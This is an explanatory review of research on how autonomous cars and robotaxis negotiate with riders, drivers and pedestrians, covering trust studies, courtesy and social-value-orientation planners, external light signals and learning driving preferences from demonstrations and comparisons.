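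Riders most often said their trust rose because the car drove cautiously and smoothly, such as by keeping a safe distance and yielding to pedestrians and cyclists. They lost trust mainly because the car did something they did not expect, such as a lane change that made no sense to them. Eleven people described sudden braking, steering or lane changes, which often startled them.

Fifteen riders commented on the car's cautious style, and most liked it, but one said it might put them off using a robotaxi when in a hurry. Another called it "stupid" when the car waited behind a stopped vehicle instead of changing lanes. A third pointed out that conservative driving is not necessarily safe. The researchers scheduled the rides outside rush hour and had two experimenters in the car, so the riders had little reason to hurry and had company if they felt nervous.

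*A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) draws on 22 rides taken by the researchers and interviews with 18 people who had used robotaxis in Chinese cities, from a single ride to more than 100. Some interviewees felt anxious because there was no driver and they could not control the car themselves. Others felt safer than in an ordinary taxi because the car drove carefully, obeyed the law and could not get angry.

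Several complained that the cars were too timid. One said that other drivers dared to cut in because the robotaxi would not compete for its lane. Another said that in Wuhan the car was always braking hard when others changed lanes or overtook, so its caution made the ride physically less comfortable. A planner that reopened the gap gradually, as RSS allows when there is no immediate danger, could stay cautious without braking hard.

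These accounts don't show how common the problems are. All 18 interviewees were under 30, and 16 had used the same service, Baidu's Apollo Go. They recalled rides from the previous six months, and people who had hated their first ride may have been less likely to volunteer.

Experience appears to build confidence. In Xie and colleagues' study, trust rose by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale during the first ride, and much of the gain remained at the second ride at least three days later. In a JD Power (2024) survey, 76% of Americans who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident about riding in a fully automated car, compared with 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20% of people in the general population who had not ridden in one. Much of that gap may exist because confident people are more willing to ride in one. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the same people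 before and after the ride.

Passengers can come to trust a car more without the car becoming safer. A rider who has had ten uneventful trips still knows almost nothing about the risk of a rare crash, and may feel at ease only out of habit.

Simulators and real roads are useful for different questions. Only a simulator can give every participant the same motion pulse or take them through the same curve in three driving styles. But participants know they cannot crash, and the platform cannot reproduce the forces of a long stop. Road studies expose riders to real forces and danger, but the company chooses the driving style and researchers cannot control the traffic. Test tracks are a useful compromise for studying braking, although a safety driver sits in the car and the hazards are staged.

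In both kinds of evidence, people prefer smooth driving with few surprises. The two differ more on how cautious the car should be. The simulator studies may exaggerate the appeal of defensive driving because a slower drive could not make their participants late, whereas a robotaxi passenger can miss a train. One of Deng and He's interviewees wanted a faster ride when in a hurry and a smoother one for elderly or pregnant passengers, but the service drove the same way for everyone.

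## Courtesy, influence and negotiation on the road

A robotaxi passenger who is running late wants the car to take the next gap in traffic, but on a busy street the gap may exist only if another driver opens it. Drivers routinely negotiate over such gaps, mostly without words. A driver who wants to change lanes edges towards the line and watches whether the car behind slows down. Drivers who are willing to wait slow down long before they have to. On a motorway, drivers drop back to let a merging car in, or close up to keep it out.

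Crosato and colleagues call such movements implicit signals, because they change the driver's own path and give others a clue to the driver's intentions. Explicit signals, such as an indicator, a flash of the headlights or a wave, carry a message without moving the car. Movement is probably more convincing, because a driver who slows down has already given up some time, which switching on an indicator doesn't require.

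A planner that misses these signals loses opportunities to proceed. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car turning left across oncoming traffic. An oncoming driver often slows to let the car turn. If the planner doesn't recognise the offer, the car waits until the road is clear.

Predicting everyone's movements jointly can keep a car from freezing, but the prediction alone doesn't determine how assertively the car should drive or how much it should give up for others.

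### Planning that counts on a reaction

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a planner that accounts for how the car's actions affect another driver. They argued that cars that first predict what other drivers will do, and then plan around that prediction, drive defensively and are hard for others to understand.

Their planner solves one optimisation inside another. For each path *r* that the car might take, the inner step finds the driver's best response:

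*h*\*(*r*) = the *h* that maximises *R*ₕ(*r*, *h*).

The outer step then chooses the car's path, with that response included:

*r*\* = the *r* that maximises *R*ᵣ(*r*, *h*\*(*r*)).

*R*ᵣ is the car's objective and *R*ₕ is the driver's. The researchers estimated *R*ₕ by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an objective that would explain recorded driving.

To search for a good path quickly, the planner needs to calculate how much the driver's response changes when the car's path changes. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis that sets out the method in full, derives this rate from the fact that the slope of *R*ₕ is zero at the driver's best response:

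d*h*\*/d*r* = −(∂²*R*ₕ/∂*h*²)⁻¹ × ∂²*R*ₕ/∂*h*∂*r*.

In an invented example, a car changes lanes in front of another driver. Let *d* measure how sharply the car cuts in, as the speed in metres per second that the driver behind would have to lose to restore a comfortable gap. Let *s* be how much the driver actually slows, also in metres per second. The driver dislikes both slowing and being too close, so *R*ₕ = −*s*² − (*d* − *s*)². The best response is *s* = *d*/2, so *s* rises by half of any increase in *d*. The formula gives the same rate, −(−4)⁻¹ × 2 = ½.

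Now let the car's own score be 6*s* − *d*², with a reward when the driver slows and leaves it more room, and a penalty for cutting in. For a planner that treats *s* as fixed, cutting in only lowers the score, so it chooses *d* = 0. The nested planner accounts for the driver slowing in response and replaces *s* with *d*/2. It then maximises 3*d* − *d*² and chooses *d* = 1.5, which makes the driver slow by 0.75 metres per second.

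The method assumes that the driver correctly guesses the car's plan over a short period and responds to it without trying to influence the car in return. Game theorists call this a leader-follower game. Sadigh argues that a full game, in which each side reasons about the other, would take too long to solve and would model people poorly, since they don't solve games in everyday tasks.

Ten licensed drivers tested the planner in a simple driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car's objective rewarded ordinary aims such as speed and avoiding collisions. In the test condition, it also rewarded a particular effect on the driver.

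| Effect rewarded | What the car did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The driver slows down | Merged in front of the driver | Drivers were significantly slower |
| The driver moves left or right | Blocked two lanes | Drivers moved to the intended side |
| The driver goes first at an intersection | Backed up slightly | Significantly more drivers went first |

The car's planner found the manoeuvre of backing up by searching for a path that would make the human driver go first. Nobody had programmed the car to use it as a signal.

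Real drivers reacted in the intended direction but not exactly as the model predicted. The study covered only one driver at a time and measured drivers' behaviour, not their opinions. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) proposes a fuller test for such planners. It measures how safe drivers feel, how they rate the other car's behaviour, how much effort the encounter takes and whether the merge succeeds, then compares the results with merges between two human drivers.

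Relying on the other driver's most likely reaction is also risky. Suppose a merging car scores 5 points for going first if the other driver yields, −50 for a near-crash if the other driver doesn't, and 2 for waiting. Going first then has the higher expected score only if the chance of yielding is above about 95%.

### Nudging to learn about a driver

A car can improve its estimate of that chance by testing the other driver. Suppose an attentive driver has an 80% chance of slowing when the car nudges towards their lane, and a distracted driver has a 20% chance. If both types are equally likely beforehand, there is an 80% chance that a driver who slows is attentive, and the same chance that one who doesn't is distracted. If the car stays in its lane, both types behave similarly, so the planner gets little information about which one it is dealing with.

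Sadigh therefore added a reward for reducing uncertainty about the driver. In a simulator, eight people either watched the road or played a game on a phone while the autonomous car nudged into their lane, braked slightly in front of them or inched into an intersection. The planner identified attentive and distracted drivers more accurately this way than by passive observation. When it found that the driver was distracted, the car returned to its own lane, braked less, or stopped and backed out of the intersection.

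A later summary, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020), shows a car that gives up a merge when the other driver seems distracted. On a real road, nudging to test whether a driver is paying attention is most dangerous when the driver is distracted, so the car needs a safe fallback, as in contingency planning.

### A penalty for inconvenience

Even if the other driver is certain to yield, it may be inconsiderate to make them. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observed that better models of people's reactions were making cars too aggressive instead of too conservative. The cars cut people off because their objectives covered only their own safety and driving quality. The researchers added a courtesy term:

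cost = own cost + *λ* × max(0, other driver's cost − other driver's cost in the alternative).

The weight *λ* sets how heavily the objective penalises inconvenience to the driver. The penalty applies only when the car makes the driver worse off than in some alternative situation, and there is no reward for making them better off. Without that comparison, the objective would penalise the car for all of the driver's inconvenience, including any the car did not cause, which could make it too cautious.

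The merge from the previous example can be extended to include the other driver. If the car goes first, it gets 5 points and the driver gets 1. If the car waits, it gets 2 and the driver gets 6. Suppose the driver would also get 6 on a road without the car. The driver then loses 5 points when the car goes first and none when it waits. If *λ* is the weight the car gives to the driver's loss, the car scores 5 − 5*λ* for going first and 2 for waiting, so it waits when *λ* is greater than 0.6.

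The choice of alternative can matter as much as the weight. Sun and colleagues compared three alternatives: the car is absent, it does everything it can to help the driver, or it carries on as before. In their simulated scene, a human driver wants to turn right into the path of the car, which is coming from the left. With either of the first two alternatives, the car slows down and lets the driver turn. With the third, the courteous car goes first, because the driver would have had to wait anyway.

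In the merge, a car already drifting into the lane might leave the driver with only 3 points if it carried on. Compared with that outcome, going first takes 2 points from the driver instead of 5, and the car yields only when *λ* is above 1.5. A planner could therefore make an inconsiderate merge look more acceptable by starting it early.

In simulation, raising *λ* made the car leave more room when it merged in front of another driver, until that driver no longer had to brake. When the other driver was going slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind them. It also waited for oncoming traffic before turning left.

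A very high weight on courtesy produced stranger behaviour. When its lane was blocked and it had to use the oncoming lane to get past, a courteous car waited for the oncoming driver. When another car came up behind, the courteous car first reversed to keep that car out of the oncoming driver's way. The researchers had programmed it to be courteous to only one person. They acknowledge that this may be impractical on a real road, and that being courteous to many people at once is difficult.

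They also tested whether courtesy helps explain human driving. They took 153 lane changes from recordings of a Californian motorway, used 100 to learn one objective with the courtesy term and one without it, and tested both on the other 53. The objective with courtesy produced paths closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. This is good evidence that people take the driver behind into account when they change lanes, but their motive may be fear of being hit rather than courtesy.

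*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) measures courtesy by how much the car changes the other driver's behaviour, rather than by how much it inconveniences them. The reward is highest when the other driver's actions are as probable with the car present as without it. This discourages the car from disrupting the other driver's plans, but it also penalises changes that the driver would welcome.

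### Limits on courtesy

A courtesy weight has no built-in limit on how much the car gives up. Geldenbott and Leung (2024), in *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions*, warn that a robot with such an objective may move backwards or freeze while it yields to everyone. They give it an inconvenience budget instead:

(cost of the chosen path − cost of the ideal path) ÷ cost of the ideal path ≤ *β*.

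The ideal path is the one the robot would take if nobody else were there. If the budget counted only travel time, a robot with a 20-second ideal path and a *β* of 0.25 could take up to 5 extra seconds to accommodate others. Geldenbott and Leung designed the budget for robots meeting pedestrians, and they let the planner violate its collision-avoidance condition at a penalty. In a car, safety would have to override the budget, so the car would keep waiting for a person in the road even after using up its 5 seconds.

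Courtesy can also help or harm traffic as a whole. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV) considering courtesy, ethics* (2023) reports that courteous cars can themselves benefit, especially in heavy traffic. In moderate and heavy traffic, the strategy it calls egoism gave better mobility and fairness but worse safety than altruism at the same level of courtesy.

A car's courtesy to other road users often delays its passengers and sometimes puts them at risk. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked a representative sample of Germans how automated cars should drive in everyday situations. Participants were willing to accept some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users. People may be more generous in a survey than as passengers running late, but the answers suggest that an objective that considers only the people in the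 car would not match what many people want. Sun and colleagues suggest that cars could be especially courteous when nobody is on board.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists already had a measure of how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others. Social value orientation expresses the balance as an angle, *φ*. Schwarting and colleagues used it for driving:

utility = cos *φ* × own reward + sin *φ* × other's reward.

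An angle can represent how a driver weighs their own reward against another person's. At 0 degrees, the driver cares only about their own reward. At 45 degrees, both rewards count equally, and at 90 degrees only the other person's counts. At a negative angle, the driver gains from the other person's loss.

The merge has the same rewards as before, 5 and 1 for going first and 2 and 6 for waiting:

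| Orientation | *φ* | Utility of going first | Utility of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 2.8 | −2.8 |
| Egoistic | 0° | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Altruistic | 90° | 1.0 | 6.0 |

The two choices are equally good when

5 cos *φ* + sin *φ* = 2 cos *φ* + 6 sin *φ*,

which gives tan *φ* = 3/5, or an angle of about 31 degrees. Above that, the car waits. The courtesy weight in the same merge had a threshold of 0.6 because tan *φ* is also the weight on the other person's outcome relative to one's own.

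A prosocial car does not always yield. If the passenger is late and going first is worth 8 to the car instead of 5, the threshold for yielding rises to about 50 degrees, so a car at 45 degrees goes first. The result therefore depends on how designers measure a passenger's delay against another driver's, which the angle does not determine. Two fully altruistic cars could also keep waiting for each other.

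Schwarting and colleagues mainly use the angle to predict other drivers. The planner calculates how an oncoming driver would move under various angles, compares each prediction with what the driver does, and favours the angle that fits best. For example, it might predict that a prosocial driver would slow from 13 to 11 metres per second within a second, while an egoistic one would stay at 13. If the driver slows to 11.5, the prosocial prediction is closer, and the car can start planning its turn.

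Unlike the leader-follower method, this one looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own plan. The researchers tested it on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The table gives the average squared error in predicted position, relative to a model that ignores interaction.

| Prediction model | Relative error |
|---|---|
| No interaction | 1.00 |
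| Interaction, with everyone egoistic | 0.95 |
| Interaction, with the best fixed angle | 0.82 |
| Interaction, with the angle updated during the merge | 0.75 |

A model of interacting but selfish drivers reduced the error by only 5%, so most of the 25% improvement came from modelling drivers as caring about each other. This fits the psychological research the paper cites, in which about half of people are prosocial and 40% are individualistic.

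Merging drivers appeared more competitive than the drivers they merged with. This may be due more to their situation than to their character, because a driver whose lane is about to end has to push in. The estimated angle can also reflect other factors the model omits, such as a driver's hurry or inattention, so it is weak evidence of character even though it is useful for prediction.

Local habits also complicate the estimate. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a virtual-reality study of encounters at intersections, notes that informal rules about merging, following distance and right of way vary by region. It cites sociologists who describe some crashes as "social accidents", in which people from different groups interpret the same situation differently. A planner calibrated in one city might therefore misclassify ordinary driving in another as selfish.

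Designers must also choose the car's own angle. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a user could set it, or that it could change with the situation and become more competitive during a merge. Lowering it towards zero would make the car more willing to go first. A negative angle would be hard to defend, because the car would give up some of its reward to make another driver worse off.

### The pedestrian's game of chicken

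Pedestrians also negotiate with cars, but they have much more to lose. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses these encounters with game theory. An earlier article, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), compares them to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

The table gives invented rewards, with the pedestrian's first:

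| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 1, 0 | −1,000, −1,000 |

A pedestrian should step out if the car will yield and wait if it won't. On most streets today, people stay on the kerb because they are unsure what the driver will do. If the car fails to stop with probability *q*, stepping out is worth (1 − *q*) − 1,000*q*, which is better than waiting only if *q* is below about one in 1,000. The pedestrian should therefore wait if one driver in 100 would fail to stop, but step out every time if only one automated car in 100,000 would.

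Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians could cross at will in front of cautious automated cars, which would make the cars slow in dense city centres. Cyclists could take the lane, and automated cars might cut in front of each other because the other car would reliably brake. Cities could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or they could turn more streets over to people on foot, which would be an improvement for pedestrians.

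The argument holds only if people can recognise an automated car. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that this could be hard while such cars are introduced gradually. Today's robotaxis are mostly easy to recognise, since many have conspicuous sensors and an empty driver's seat. A privately owned automated car with someone behind the wheel is much harder to identify.

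It also requires the car to yield reliably. One of Deng and He's interviewees complained about drivers cutting in on a timid robotaxi, which fits the game's prediction, though the complaint concerned drivers rather than pedestrians. A more assertive car may go first while someone is on the kerb, but it still has to stop for anyone already in the road.

A car designed to yield reliably can still hit someone if it cannot stop in time or, like Uber's test car in Tempe, fails to recognise the person. People can safely take advantage of a robotaxi's caution only when it is moving slowly or is far away, and they may misjudge its speed or distance.

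The game also leaves out other reasons people wait. In *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, a virtual-reality experiment from 2022, participants delivered pizza through city traffic. The experiment varied whether the cars were automated, how urgent the delivery was and what social pressure participants faced, such as other people obeying the rules or an authority enforcing them. In the example above, a pedestrian who would lose more than 1 point by breaking a rule in public waits even for a car that is certain to stop.

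The premises therefore best fit a slow, clearly marked robotaxi in a crowded street. A good test of whether people exploit such cars would compare how often people step out in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars at the same crossings, at similar speeds and distances, and repeat the comparison as people gain experience with robotaxis. TRL, a British transport research organisation, raises the same issue for drivers, who may change how they drive if they know that automated cars avoid risk. It notes that the effect may depend on how many automated cars there are and how easily drivers can recognise them.

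### Motion that is easy to read

Some needless waiting happens because neither side can tell what the other intends. Researchers call motion legible when an observer can infer its purpose early. A car that moves towards one side of its lane well before passing a cyclist is more legible than one that swerves at the last moment, even if both leave the same gap.

Geldenbott and Leung encourage such early movement with a markup factor, which penalizes later actions more heavily. With a markup of 1.1 per planning step, the penalty for a turn made ten steps from now is about 2.6 times that for the same turn made immediately. The robot therefore turns early, and people can see which side it has chosen. In simulations, including some where people controlled the simulated humans, they found their planner safer and more fluent than other methods.

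According to Crosato and colleagues, pedestrians deciding whether to cross rely more on a car's distance than on its time of arrival. This makes early signals more important for faster cars. A car four seconds away is 40 metres away at 10 metres per second and 60 metres away at 15 metres per second. More people cross in front of the faster car because it is farther away, although they have no more time to cross and the car needs a longer distance to stop.

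Pedestrians signal through movement as well. They may step onto the road or look at an approaching car to assert their right of way, and some use eye contact or hand gestures to check that the driver has seen them. A planner that detects only pedestrians' positions will miss some of these signals.

### Lights and messages on the car

Pedestrians cannot exchange eye contact or waves with a driver when the driver's seat is empty. *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* (2026) cites evidence that more than a third of human drivers fail to yield at marked crosswalks, so pedestrians have good reason to look for a sign that a car will stop. An external human-machine interface (eHMI) replaces some of the driver's signals with lights, symbols, text or sound.

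According to *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival*, a 2025 paper, an interface for communicating with people outside the car can show that the car has detected someone, what it is about to do, whether it is driving itself, or what the other person should do. Some of these messages carry more responsibility than others. "Stopping" describes what the car is doing, while "OK to cross" gives advice that might be wrong if another vehicle is coming in the next lane.

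Crosato and colleagues review substantial evidence that an automated car's signals help pedestrians deal with it, but researchers have not agreed on the best design. People understood that a car was yielding better when it flashed its headlights than when it showed an unfamiliar band of light. The message "OK to cross" influenced them more than "stopping", so it is more dangerous when it is wrong. Bad weather and poor light can also make the signals hard to see.

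The signals worked best when the car's movement agreed with them. They did not make pedestrians more willing to cross if the car braked harshly or did not yield. People who trust a light too much may also pay less attention to the car's speed, which is dangerous if the light fails. Combining signals with movement could work better than using signals alone.

A familiar signal can be ambiguous. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) studied 30 people in virtual reality as a car slowed either for them or for traffic ahead, with flashing headlights or a pulsing band of light. A pedestrian who takes the slowing as an invitation could step out just as the traffic clears and the car speeds up again, and a light that means only "slowing" would not prevent this misunderstanding.

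*The Effectiveness of eHMI Displays on Pedestrian–Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Mixed-Traffic Environments* describes tests with a real automated shuttle on a university street. The display designs included a flashing green light, because green usually means permission or safety in traffic. The shuttle's top speed was 15 mph, so the tests cannot show how people would respond to the same light on a faster car.

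### When influence becomes bullying

A car can influence people by showing its intentions or by leaving them no good alternative. In the 2016 simulator study, the same method that made a car back up to let someone through also made it block two lanes to push a driver into the third. Driving is assertive if it takes gaps that others can accommodate without danger, but aggressive if it forces them to react to avoid harm.

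*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a simulation in which an automated car tested how fast the driver behind wanted to go. If the driver preferred a high speed, the car manoeuvred towards a gap in the next lane and braked to block the driver, who then changed lanes. The aim was to help the driver merge into the widest gap, but a driver on a real motorway might see only a car braking in front of them for no apparent reason.

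*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that optimising an automated car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" human drivers. The goal was to arrange cars so that more traffic could get through. This could benefit most drivers, including some of those the cars influence, but no one asked the influenced drivers for their consent.

Defenders of influence can reply that a car affects other people whatever it does, even if its planner ignores those effects. If it hangs back, drivers behind have to wait or overtake, and others may cut in. Human drivers also edge into gaps without waiting to be let in, and a car that never did so might wait a long time in dense traffic.

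The more useful distinction is whether the other person can easily refuse. A driver who sees a car edge towards the lane can keep going if the car is ready to withdraw. A driver stuck behind a car that brakes on purpose can refuse only by staying slow, and one who has to swerve has no real choice. On this view, a car may test how a driver responds only if the driver can safely ignore it, and it must not use the driver's fear of a crash to make them comply.

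The methods in this section can enforce part of that. A constraint can rule out merges that force others to brake hard, and a courtesy term can make the car avoid smaller inconveniences to them. Neither measures whether the car has misled someone. A car that pretended to merge could cause very little delay and still lead drivers to distrust its signals.

People also adapt to a car that influences them. In experiments with repeated encounters, participants yielded to the car at first but less often as they got used to it. Researchers have proposed making the car less predictable so that its influence lasts. That would make its motion less legible, and drivers who cannot tell what a car will do have less time to make room for it safely.

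## Learning driving preferences from people

In the merge described above, a car with a courtesy weight of 0.5 goes first and one with a weight of 0.7 waits. Few people could say which weight they want. Designers could guess, but hand-written objectives often contain errors their authors did not notice. Preference learning instead infers the objective from people's demonstrations, choices, ratings or corrections.

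Most of these methods describe a drive by its features, which are measurements such as jerk, delay and distance from other cars. The score is a weighted sum of them:

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … = *w*·*f*.

Engineers usually choose the features, and the software learns the weights from people.

### Demonstrations

In a demonstration, a person drives while the car records the situation and the driver's actions. The simplest way to use the recording is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to output the action the driver took in each situation. The survey *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) traces the idea to ALVINN, an early system that followed lanes with a simple neural network. Today's systems use the same principle with much deeper networks.

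Another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishes three things that can go wrong. The model may fit the recorded actions badly. It may also average strategies that make sense only separately. If half the drivers steer 1 metre to the left of a box in the road and half steer 1 metre to the right, a model that minimises its average squared error drives straight into the box. The model's own small errors can also take the car into situations that the recordings do not contain. A driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane never shows how to recover from being half a metre to one side, so a car that drifts there may make a bigger mistake next.

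Developers can add noise during training so that the model practises recovering. *Physical AI* also argues for demonstrations because they capture skills that are hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Much of driving is also hard to specify, such as how far to edge out at a blind corner.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the objective behind a person's driving, while behavioural cloning copies only the actions. A planner can then apply the inferred objective on streets the driver never visited. *Driving with Style* (2019) uses inverse reinforcement learning to set the weights of a general-purpose planner from recordings of a human driver.

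### Why many objectives fit the same driving

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls inferring an objective from demonstrations ill-posed, because several objectives can make the same behaviour optimal. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an objective that scores every drive as zero fits any demonstration, since no other drive would have scored higher. Multiplying all the weights by ten also leaves the best way of driving unchanged, as does adding the safe form of reward shaping.

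Some of the ambiguity affects how the car will drive elsewhere. Suppose a driver always slows down to pass a parked van, which adds 4 seconds to the trip and avoids one unit of risk. The driver must then weight a unit of risk more than 4 times as heavily as a second of delay, but the ratio could be 5 or 500. The car would drive the same way on this street with either ratio. On a street where slowing down adds 20 seconds and avoids the same risk, the car would slow down with a ratio of 500 but not with a ratio of 5.

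The most common remedy, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people usually choose good drives but sometimes choose worse ones:

P(drive) ∝ exp(score of the drive).

Suppose a driver slows down 9 times out of 10 when it delays the trip by 4 seconds, and half the time when it delays the trip by 8. Let *r* be the weight on a unit of risk and *s* the weight on a second. The odds of slowing down are exp(*r* − 4*s*) = 9 in the first case and exp(*r* − 8*s*) = 1 in the second. The solution is *s* = 0.55 and *r* = 4.4. We can calculate these weights only because the driver doesn't always make the same choice.

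This only works if the inconsistency reflects the trade-off. A driver who failed to slow down because they were looking at a phone would seem to care less about risk than they do.

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the maximum-entropy method to learn personal weights from recordings of everyday driving. Bayesian methods assign a probability to every candidate objective, but the result depends on the starting probabilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) argues for describing the remaining ambiguity rather than adding assumptions until only one objective is left, and notes that other kinds of evidence may reduce the ambiguity.

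In *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that most inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that one objective produced all the recorded driving. If the data combine a patient driver and a hurried one, the learned objective may suit neither. Their method learns a distribution of objectives instead, and the driving styles it found in real data matched those that people identified in a user study.

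Better inference still can't recover a preference that people's driving doesn't express. Basu's passengers showed that people may want a car that drives more defensively than they do.

### Comparisons

People can also watch two drives and say which they prefer. They don't have to drive well or put a number on anything. The usual model of their answers is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w*·(*f*(A) − *f*(B)))).

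Suppose path A is smoother than path B by one unit but takes 3 seconds longer. The rider gives smoothness a weight of 1.2 per unit and delay a weight of −0.3 per second. A's score is therefore higher by 1.2 − (0.3 × 3) = 0.3, so the rider picks A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)), or about 57%. The rider would pick A about 71% of the time if it were only 1 second slower, and about 14% of the time if it were 10 seconds slower.

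The formula allows for mistakes and changes of mind, which are most likely when two paths are almost equally good. The size of the weights reflects how consistent the rider is. If both weights were twice as large, the rider would rank paths in the same order but pick A 65% of the time in the original example.

To learn the weights, the software starts with a range of candidate weights and raises or lowers the probability of each according to how well it predicted the rider's answer. Suppose a rider is equally likely to be patient, with the weights above, or hurried, with a weight of −0.6 per second of delay. A hurried rider would pick A 35% of the time, compared with 57% for a patient one. If the rider picks A, the probability that they are patient rises from 50% to 57 / (57 + 35), or about 62%.

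A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so ten choices can separate at most 1,024 candidates, even if the rider never makes a mistake. A demonstration carries far more information. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) combine the two because good demonstrations are hard to get and comparisons alone are inefficient. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) uses a similar idea to tune a driving planner. It uses recordings of human drivers to build a rough model of what people want, then refines the model with a passenger's choices, although the passenger in its driving example was simulated.

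### Choosing the next question

Some questions are much more useful than others, as the patient and hurried riders show:

| Path A compared with path B | Patient rider picks A | Hurried rider picks A | Chance the rider is patient, after picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units smoother, 1 s slower | 96% | 95% | 50% |
| 1 unit smoother, 3 s slower | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| 3 units smoother, 9 s slower | 71% | 14% | 83% |

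Active learning methods choose each question by estimating how much the answer would reveal about a person's driving preferences. Asking whether someone would accept one second of delay for a much smoother ride would reveal little, because almost everyone would say yes.

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had the computer design each question from scratch, including the traffic scene and the two paths for a person to compare. Each answer removes part of the range of remaining candidate reward functions, which they call a volume. The computer looks for the question whose less helpful answer would remove the most.

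With the formula above, that rule picks the question whose two answers are closest to equally likely. It could therefore pick two identical paths, which would split the answers exactly 50:50 and teach nothing. Sadigh's thesis avoids this in practice by using a simplified update, under which identical paths remove no volume. Later methods choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which also rules out identical paths.

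The researchers first tested their method on a simulated user with known weights for five features: staying on the road, keeping to a lane, speed, heading and avoiding the other car. They scored how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights, with 0 as the starting score and 1 as a perfect match. Their method learned significantly faster than one that picked scenes at random, and faster than one that chose the best question from a fixed list. After 200 questions, its estimates were close to the true weights.

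Sadigh also proves that planning only one question ahead removes at least 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy, provided the method can ask about three times as many questions. The proof does not account for errors from sampling the candidates or searching for the best question.

In the test with people, the software started from a typical set of weights and asked each person ten questions. Participants then rated drives on a seven-point scale and preferred the one based on their learned weights to drives based on altered weights. But most participants ended up with very similar weights, so the test does not show that the method can personalise a car. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the limited features and simulator. The common starting point and the small number of questions may also have contributed.

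Later studies used more questions. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) reports that 70 questions were enough for sensible simulated driving when speed was fixed and the software controlled only the steering. Most people's weights were again very close, although two people seemed to accept a slightly more aggressive style. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten people each answered 150 questions about driving. The software prepared the questions ten at a time because choosing each one separately made people wait. Random questions were quick to produce but often repeated what earlier answers had already shown.

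Answering 70 questions at 10 seconds each would take almost 12 minutes, longer than many taxi rides. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) spreads the questions over the drive and asks only when the answer affects what the car should do next. For example, the car might ask whether to slow down behind another vehicle or overtake it. In the paper's driving tests, this method needed fewer questions on average than two alternatives and produced better driving. But the passenger has little time to think if the car asks just before overtaking, so the car needs a safe default if nobody answers.

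Getting more information from each answer also reduces the number of questions needed. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), people choose a path and also name the feature that mattered. Someone might prefer path A for its speed or its distance from another car, and the choice alone does not show which. Basu's thesis reports that asking for the feature led to more accurate estimates of driving preferences than comparisons alone and increased people's trust in the system. However, people may not know their real reasons and can only pick from the features on offer.

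### Comfort labels and hand pressure

Ratings seem more informative than choices between drives because "2 out of 10" conveys how bad a drive was, but people find it hard to give exact scores, and one person's 6 may be another's 8. A simple label, such as "comfortable" or "uncomfortable", avoids much of both problems, and passengers can give it during the ride.

Kalabić, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Learning autonomous vehicle passengers’ preferred driving styles using g-g plots*, tested such labels at MERL, a Mitsubishi Electric research laboratory. Participants sat in a motion simulator that let them feel forward, backward and sideways acceleration. A screen showed the road, and the steering wheel turned by itself. A g-g plot shows forward and backward acceleration on one axis and sideways acceleration on the other. A boundary on the plot marked the strongest combinations the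 car was allowed to use.

Each positive or negative label changed the boundary directly while the car was driving. Suppose a car may corner at up to 2 m/s² and takes a bend of 50-metre radius at 10 m/s. If a complaint lowers the limit to 1.8 m/s², the car will take the bend at about 9.5 m/s. Because the passenger is adjusting a constraint, the software does not have to infer a full objective.

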